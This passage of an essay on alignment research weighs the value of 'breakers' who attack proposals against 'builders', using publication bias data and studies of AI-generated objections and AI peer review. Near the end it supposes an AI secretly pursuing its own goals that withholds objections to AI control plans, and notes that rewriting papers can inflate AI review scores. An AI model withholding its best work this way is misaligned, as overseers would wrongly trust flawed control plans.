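Breakers may face career risks that builders do not. Alignment is a small field, and a person who refutes a colleague's agenda may later need a reference from that colleague or a job on the same team.

Matolcsi, who left his work trial at ARC unconvinced, reports the opposite experience. He says he is very eager to criticise other people's theoretical agendas, and that he keeps getting jobs and conference invitations because the field respects criticism. He also says ARC received his criticism extremely well, which fits with its support for him while he wrote his posts.

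This is good evidence about ARC but weak evidence about the field, because people who lost a job over their criticism may be reluctant to write about it, and people who kept quiet to protect their prospects leave no record. His case shows another drawback of criticizing, since he later publicly withdrew part of his objection and called one possible reason for changing his mind embarrassing.

The rewards are mixed too, since some contests paid only for proposals and others gave top prizes to work about failure.

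### Missing negative results in other sciences

Psychologists have measured how often unwelcome results go unreported. For a registered report, a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results, so a disappointing result cannot keep it from being published. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

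Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, since researchers might choose registered reports for claims they already doubt. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons, which cover all studies with plans published in advance. In one, 64% of these studies had positive results, compared with 79% of other studies. In the other, the figures were 48% and 66%.

The problem is also serious in medicine. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results are published, but only 48% of those with negative results are. If half of 100 trials were positive, readers would see 49 positive trials and 24 negative ones, and would conclude that the drugs had worked in two-thirds of trials.

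The analogy with alignment is imperfect. A negative result in psychology is usually a failure to find an effect, which readers can blame on a small sample or a poor method, whereas a counterexample is a discovery that anyone can check if it consists of numbers or a proof. A failed attack is a closer match for the missing trials. Someone who spends a month trying to break a proposal and finds nothing has learned something useful but has little to publish.

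Failed attacks that go unreported can deprive a funder of important information. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a proposal has a fatal flaw, and that a careful attack would find the flaw 60% of the time if it exists. After one failed attack, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. After a second, independent attack fails, it falls to about 14%. If neither failure is reported, the funder's estimate stays at 50%. The evidence from other sciences therefore supports paying people to report failed attacks more than offering larger prizes for successful ones.

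### Why builders and breakers need each other

Building and breaking are each worth more when there is enough of the other, though much of the dispute treats them as rivals for the same money. Suppose builders publish ten precise proposals a year, and one breaker can examine four of them properly. Two breakers would be fully occupied, a third would have only two proposals left to examine, and a fourth could only give second opinions. If only three of the ten were precise enough to attack, one breaker could handle them all. But with no breakers, an eleventh proposal would add little, because nobody would know whether it was better than the other ten.

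Outsiders could find mistakes in a natural latents theorem and a debate proof because both were stated precisely, whereas Matolcsi had no finished algorithm to attack.

Someone also has to put counterexamples to use. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, an opinion piece, argues that psychologists pursue results instead of problems, and that their findings would not add up to cumulative knowledge even if all of them replicated. Unrelated counterexamples would have the same weakness. Christiano's loop avoids it by turning each failure story into a requirement for the next algorithm.

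Breaking is therefore not always undervalued. The best candidates for more money are slow, careful attempts to break precise proposals that several people are about to build on. Paying a builder to make a vague proposal precise is probably worth more than another quick objection to it.

### What AI does to the price of an objection

People can now get objections from AI systems very easily, but the usefulness of these objections depends on how people can check them. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can check by experiment or formal methods from conceptual research, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. He counts critiques of alignment approaches that nobody can test yet as conceptual research, and considers people's record of judging such work fairly weak.

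Mathematics is an easier case than alignment. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave GPT models up to three attempts to prove or refute each one. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. The median cost was $0.97 for a first attempt, $0.41 for a second and $1.71 for a third. At those prices, all the attempts would cost about $400, or a little over $3 for each proposed answer.

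Many of the counterexamples were shallow. AI reviewers judged that a specialist would routinely try about 60% of those that came from the first two attempts and passed a check by another copy of the same model. Some were correct but only exploited loose wording. The models answered one conjecture with the trivial group, which has only one element, and another with a graph made of a single point. The mathematicians who posed these conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases and could do so by adding a few words.

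The third attempt, on the conjectures that the first two had not resolved, produced 11 proofs and only six counterexamples, five of which needed a less obvious construction. This suggests that the models were better at breaking conjectures early on partly because some were easy to break. Jenne and her co-authors did not ask experts to verify any of the answers, and a copy of the same model may share its mistakes.

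Formal proof can remove some of that doubt. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes how to train models to find counterexamples and prove in Lean that they work. The trained models succeeded on 49.8% of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 25.4% for the best other model. As with Lorell's proof, a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the builder meant.

AI reviewers also look for flaws in whole papers, with uneven results. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reviewed 22,977 submissions to a major AI conference in less than a day, for under $1 each. In a voluntary survey using a five-point scale, authors and reviewers rated it 0.67 points better than human reviewers at identifying technical errors. They also thought it was more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to make technical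 errors itself. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and conference officials who answered said that an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

How many errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the model. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 30 recent papers with 357 planted errors. Three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Most of the twelve had false-positive rates below 10%, and most false alarms were objections to the mathematics. The results in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) were more discouraging. The AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been shown.

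### The cost of plausible but wrong objections

Conceptual objections are harder to check, and models can be confidently wrong about them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, AI safety and other subjects in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They rated each critique on, among other things, how central its target was to the position and how successfully it attacked that target, and a decisive objection needs to do well on both.

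One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave this critique 0.9 out of 1, while three experts gave it 0.05 or less. The first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so anyone can accept it without accepting a moral claim. The moral claim comes in through the second premise, that all her beliefs are true.

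GPT-5 was the best judge among the models they tested, but it agreed with the main expert less closely than another expert did. On a measure where zero means perfect agreement, GPT-5 scored 0.208 and the other expert 0.139. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may now match the other expert. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, now follows models' scores on a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions.

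The experts' own ratings give some reason for optimism about conceptual work. Up to six of them rated 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. Only three large disagreements remained afterward. In one case, raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion largely agreed on its strength. Carlsmith may therefore be too pessimistic about judging single objections, even if he is right about whole research agendas. But this was a small group of colleagues, and the process took a lot of expert time.

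Paying experts to judge objections could become the main cost of breaking proposals. Cooper and colleagues took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique when both the critique and the position it addressed were short. If an AI system produces 1,000 short objections at $1 each and 20 are decisive, an expert who spends 10 minutes on each of the 1,000 will need 167 hours, or more than eight hours per decisive objection. Objections to something as long as the ELK report would take far longer to judge.

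Another model could filter the objections first. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained on expert ratings that improved mostly at telling weak critiques apart, many of them written by models. If such a filter removed 80% of the bad objections and kept 90% of the decisive ones, the expert would have 214 left to read. Reading them would take about 36 hours, or two hours for each of the 18 decisive objections. The filter would also discard two decisive objections, possibly the most unusual ones.

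Running more models may help less than it seems. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers agree with one another too much, both about the same paper and across different papers, so a thousand objections might contain far fewer distinct ones. Baumann and colleagues also found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its AI review scores. A builder could therefore polish a flawed proposal until the AI reviewers approved of it.

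Carlsmith adds that people often know whether a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but find this harder to tell with an AI. An AI secretly pursuing its own goals might withhold its best work. If so, an objection to a plan for controlling AI systems would be an obvious thing to withhold, and a builder would wrongly take the AI's silence as a sign that the plan was sound.

AI also makes building easier, as Lorell's Lean proof showed, so there may be more proposals to attack. The value of human breakers will probably depend less on how many objections they can produce and more on how well they judge which ones matter.

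### Measuring the value of a break

The six cases show some of the costs of breaking but very little of what it saved. An experiment could measure both. A funder with 40 precise proposals could choose 20 at random, pay for an independent attack on each before the work begins, and give the other 20 an ordinary review. Two years later, the funder could compare how much each group spent on work that a flaw made useless. A trial of this size would detect only a large benefit. If four of the attacked proposals and eight of the others failed because of a flaw that someone could have found at the start, the difference could easily be due to chance.

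Breakers could also announce what they will attack and for how long, as in registered reports, and then publish the outcome whether or not the attack succeeds. This would make failed attacks public and show how many hours a successful one usually takes.

The hardest number to measure is t, the time builders would have taken to find a flaw themselves. Whenever they receive an objection, they could write down an estimate of t, whether they already knew about the objection, and what they changed in response. Their estimates would be rough, but better than what they would remember several years later. If the builders did not know which objections came from AI systems, the same records would show whether human or AI breakers prompted more changes per hour spent checking their objections.
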